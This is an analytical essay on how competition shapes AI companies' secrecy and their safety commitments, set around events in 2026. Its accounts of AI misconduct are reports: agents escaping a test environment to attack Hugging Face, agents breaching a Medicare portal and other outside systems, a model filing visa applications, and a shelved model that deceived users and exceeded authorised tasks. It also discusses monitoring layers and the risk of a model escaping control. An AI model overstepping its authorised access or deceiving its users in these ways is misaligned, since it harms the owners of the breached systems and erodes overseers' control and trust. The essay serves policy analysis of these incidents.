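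By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judged the behaviour reckless. Because these accounts embarrassed the companies, they are more credible than good news would be.

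Disclosure can still be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents a company hasn't disclosed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the most serious incidents, but the reports go to a state office, not the public.

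### Which reasons justify which secrets

Commercial advantage is a good explanation for why companies keep their methods secret, because a competitor who reads how to train a model more cheaply can do it too. It is a weaker justification from the public's point of view, since the same knowledge might help other people make AI safer.

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Keeping work unpublished doesn't stop an employee from stealing it. To guard against theft, a company also has to limit which employees can copy its weights, and Zuckerberg's thumb-drive argument is weaker if the company does this well.

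Misuse is the best reason for withholding the weights of a model that is good at hacking or biology. A company can refuse dangerous requests on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and skilled users can train the safeguards away. This protection may not last long, because Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. If that gap holds, withholding a dangerous model gives defenders roughly that long to fix their software before someone releases a similar model.

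National security can justify hiding details of an unrepaired flaw in a power station, but hiding a model's escape from a test is harder to justify on those grounds. Rivals would learn little from knowing about the escape, and other laboratories could use the information to prevent the same accident.

### Checking a claim from outside

Companies often publish results without the methods behind them. This hardly matters for a proof, since anyone can run the Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Anthropic trained the research version of Claude. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a long paper about what superintelligence might be, but it doesn't explain how the company is trying to build it.

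A few excellent results don't establish a claim of superintelligence, especially when the company chooses which ones to show. Readers could calculate that OpenAI's model had made progress on only 9% of its mathematics problems because they knew how many problems the model had been given. Without that total, nobody could have distinguished it from one that nearly always succeeds.

Test scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data. A model that remembers those 60 answers and gets half of the other questions right scores 80%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. Outsiders can test a public model with new questions, but they can't test a model that the company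 keeps internal.

Secrecy also makes a rival's fears harder to correct. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built more of its own, and then satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a few.

Denying a secret superintelligence project does little to reassure a rival. Suppose the United States sees a 20% chance that China has one. China would deny it either way, so the denial leaves the estimate at 20%. If inspectors with an 80% chance of detecting a real project find nothing, the estimate falls to about 5%. If secrecy reduces their chance of detecting it to 30%, the estimate falls only to about 15%. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where the United States puts its own chance of losing control at 10%, it would hold back if its estimate for China were 5% but build if it were 15%.

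More openness isn't always safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams may take greater risks when they know how close their rivals are. But a company can let independent testers examine an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their verdict. This would make a claim of superintelligence much easier to check without revealing to competitors how to build the model.

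### The Super Intelligence Force

The American government has begun to arrange such access, largely for itself. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump's aim that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", by which he means AI in general. The Force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

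The Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

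Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the new AI task force to let six leading companies regulate themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety and judge their own work. He wants a national laboratory to help decide what to measure and civil society groups to have a formal role.

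There is no public evidence that the Force has moved companies' research into classified channels. Having an intelligence chief in charge and the Pentagon running the reporting system makes such a move easier, but reports to the government could also reveal incidents that companies would otherwise keep secret.

Under an earlier measure, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified hacking tests to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

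Race language directly shaped this order by reducing how long the government could examine an unreleased model. Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May with a 90-day review. According to R&D World, he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand after Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks called to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. The version he signed twelve days later had a shorter review period.

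Secret information also flows from the government to the companies. On 8 December the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence about China's AI work with leading American companies to help them keep their lead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the newspaper's judgement that this appeared to break with a long-standing policy against giving American firms foreign trade secrets. China said it was "gravely concerned" (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). If the CIA overestimates China's progress, the companies may speed up in response, and independent researchers won't be able to correct the mistake because they can't see the intelligence.

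## Effects on safety commitments

AI companies have promised to slow down or even stop if competition made AI development dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped or weakened several of these promises, sometimes citing competition as the reason. In 2026 both companies also chose to hold back some work.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

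To apply this commitment, someone has to decide whether the rival shares the right values, whether the machine it is building would be AGI, and how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI named no outside judge, and it had an interest in deciding that the conditions had not been met.

The trigger could also fail when everyone agreed that AGI was near. Suppose four equally strong companies are competing, and it is certain that at least one of them will build AGI within two years. If "success" means getting there first, each has a 25% chance, so no rival reaches the threshold. The promise would then take effect only if one rival were far ahead, although a close race is more likely to make companies cut corners. If "success" means building AGI at all, several rivals could qualify at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help.

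The situation in September 2026 came close to the one OpenAI had described. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says it was by then winning the commercial race. Brockman, meanwhile, thought OpenAI's own Astra model might qualify as AGI. OpenAI could have avoided having to help Anthropic by arguing either that Anthropic was not close to AGI or that OpenAI had got there first.

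By then OpenAI had left the promise out of a new statement of its principles, Euronews (2026) reported in April. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. This is a reason not to help one rival finish first, although Altman does not seem to have explained dropping the promise this way.

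Money may also have played a part. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI had listed the promise and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 to attract more investment. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission at that time. OpenAI wanted much of that investment to keep up with its competitors, so the race may have contributed indirectly.

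### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups, and did not mention competition.

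In July 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units at the time and set aside 20. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware, the total would multiply by 3.75 each year, and the team's 20 units would be about 5% of it after one year and 0.4% after three. According to Fortune's sources in 2024, OpenAI did not provide the computing power it had promised.

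Leike's complaint suggests that products were competing with safety for scarce chips. He is a credible source because he led the team, but he had just resigned unhappily and soon joined Anthropic. His complaint points to commercial pressure in general more than to a race to superintelligence, because OpenAI would have wanted those chips for ChatGPT anyway. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it did not publish how much computing power it had.

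### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a term in a safety policy that lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- check thoroughly that the dangers it faces really are different
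- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Under the last condition in the full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would have to stay safer than the developer whose release triggered the clause, but that developer might have set a very low standard. Fortune (2025) quoted several critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

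The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI's refusal to explain it protects people much less. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's models easier to control. If one company's model has a 5% chance of escaping control and a second company becomes equally careless, the chance that at least one model escapes rises to nearly 10%.

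Google DeepMind's condition is looser. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Under this wording, the company could decline to adopt the protocols because others have not adopted similar ones, even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

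Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It also promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 24 February, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The earlier clause described when Anthropic could do less because of its rivals, but this one describes when it must do more. Anthropic's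 leaders decide whether it is leading, however, and outsiders could disagree with them about that as easily as about superintelligence. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

OpenAI's clause may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

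California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but this does not necessarily prevent them from using competitor clauses. A company that lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause in its published framework is still following that framework. It can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

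Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The trigger was a model's tested abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so the policy did not need a definition of AGI.

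Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition for its new policy. It said its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it. The company also doubted that one company could achieve the strongest protections by itself. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and requires regular risk reports, some with outside review.

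Anthropic's main argument is that a careful company that pauses may let a careless one take the lead. Whether that is right depends on how careless the others are. Suppose the risk of disaster depends on which company first builds a very powerful AI. If Anthropic doesn't pause, it has a 50% chance of coming first, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does. If it pauses, that risk falls to 5%, but its chance of coming first falls to 20%.

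| Risk if a rival comes first | Total risk without a pause | Total risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 17% |
| 12% | 11% | 10.6% |

With these invented numbers, pausing helps if the rival's risk is below about 13%. Nobody can measure that risk, and a company that wants to keep going has a motive to believe it is higher.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that its rules allowed the change, since it had always said it would update the policy. But the critics seem right that the change removed the most valuable part of its promise to pause. Anthropic would give up little by pausing when no competitor is close, so the promise matters most when rivals are "blazing ahead", a situation Anthropic could easily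 have foreseen in 2023.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

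This is good evidence that a company in a close race can still hold back a product. The setback was moderate, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so there were commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back.

OpenAI had also raised its protections for an earlier Astra model. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that this was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards at that level, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI apparently accepted that overhead for a model whose abilities it had tested. Three years earlier,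 it had promised a similar share of its computing to prepare for superintelligence but failed to deliver it.

*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models as part of its response to the July breach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

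### Anthropic delays its next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries coordinate limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these.

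On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment.

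Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They can both be right, because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its rivals, while the forecasters were estimating when anyone will reach those capabilities. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped, so the worldwide delay would be much shorter than six weeks.

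The estimate supports Anthropic's February argument that a company acting alone gives up a lot and achieves little. It also partly supports critics who think the delay is mostly symbolic. But two or three days may not be the whole benefit. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, that would reduce a risk the forecast was not designed to measure.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests he would accept a longer wait if competitors had to wait too. Investors did not seem to mind either measure. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though other news may have contributed.

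Amodei still cites competition while slowing down. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. One recent example fits. Two months after Anthropic committed to evaluators working inside the company, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but it also had its own reasons after the July breach.

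Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes others to race too. He considers this a bad tradeoff if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei acknowledges both that the strategy works better for a leading company and that leading speeds up the field.

### The White House accord

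On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI by executive order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
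2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's four layers mostly specify who checks whom, so a company with weak controls that worked as designed might pass every check. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence, which both say they are building a form of superintelligence, did not sign.

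A company that publicly claimed to have outside audits when it had none could still face legal action, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers and investors. The accord may also make later legislation easier, since it mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

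The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could help them share safety methods, but the companies might still be unable to agree to slow down together, even if they all wanted to. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

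### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

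The accusation is a largely accurate description of what Anthropic does. Amodei has written that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen at Anthropic and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Whether this makes the company unsafe depends on the standard. Anthropic would probably seem safer when compared with its competitors than with an ideal company that refused to build such systems. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they are unlikely to agree on which standard to use.

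Amodei announced the training delay twelve days after the statement. He had reason to answer his critics, but Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November and may well have decided on the delay before the statement was published.

### What competition caused

The companies' own explanations are useful evidence of what caused these changes, though they are incomplete.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Other likely reasons |
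|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its promise to assist a rival | None specifically | Restructuring; the promise was almost impossible to apply |
| OpenAI closes Superalignment | Spreading its work across research groups | Its leaders had left; products needed chips |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Rivals might release high-risk systems | A wish for flexibility |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition, lack of regulation, ambiguous tests | A pause would have cost it sales |
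| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Scrutiny after the July breach; a deceptive model is a poor product |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Better security and alignment | It was ahead and could afford a delay; public criticism |

Companies expressly cited what rivals might do to justify only the competitor clause and Anthropic's February decision. Neither justification depended on anyone being close to superintelligence. A company that fears losing customers to a cheaper chatbot has much the same reason to relax its rules.

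Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was winning. This also fits the race model described earlier, in which a leader that knows its position takes more precautions as its lead grows. But this is only one case, and the July breach would have worried a company in any position.

Promises tied to measured abilities have a somewhat better record than promises tied to AGI. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. OpenAI did the same for Astra's hacking ability. By contrast, OpenAI took no known action in eight years on its promise to help a rival close to AGI.

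But Anthropic's promise to pause was also tied to measured abilities, and the company dropped it anyway. The difference may be that a company can keep selling its model while it does extra monitoring, but falls further behind every week that it pauses training. The promises that companies kept were both measurable and commercially manageable, so these few cases can't show how much measurement helped. Measurement did make the February change hard to hide. Critics could compare the old threshold with the new policy on the day it appeared, whereas OpenAI never had to say whether a rival had come close enough to AGI.

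Amodei has since made another promise that would be very hard to check, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay to pretraining will be easier to judge. If the evaluators working inside Anthropic still find its security or alignment inadequate in January, the company can wait longer or start training and explain why.
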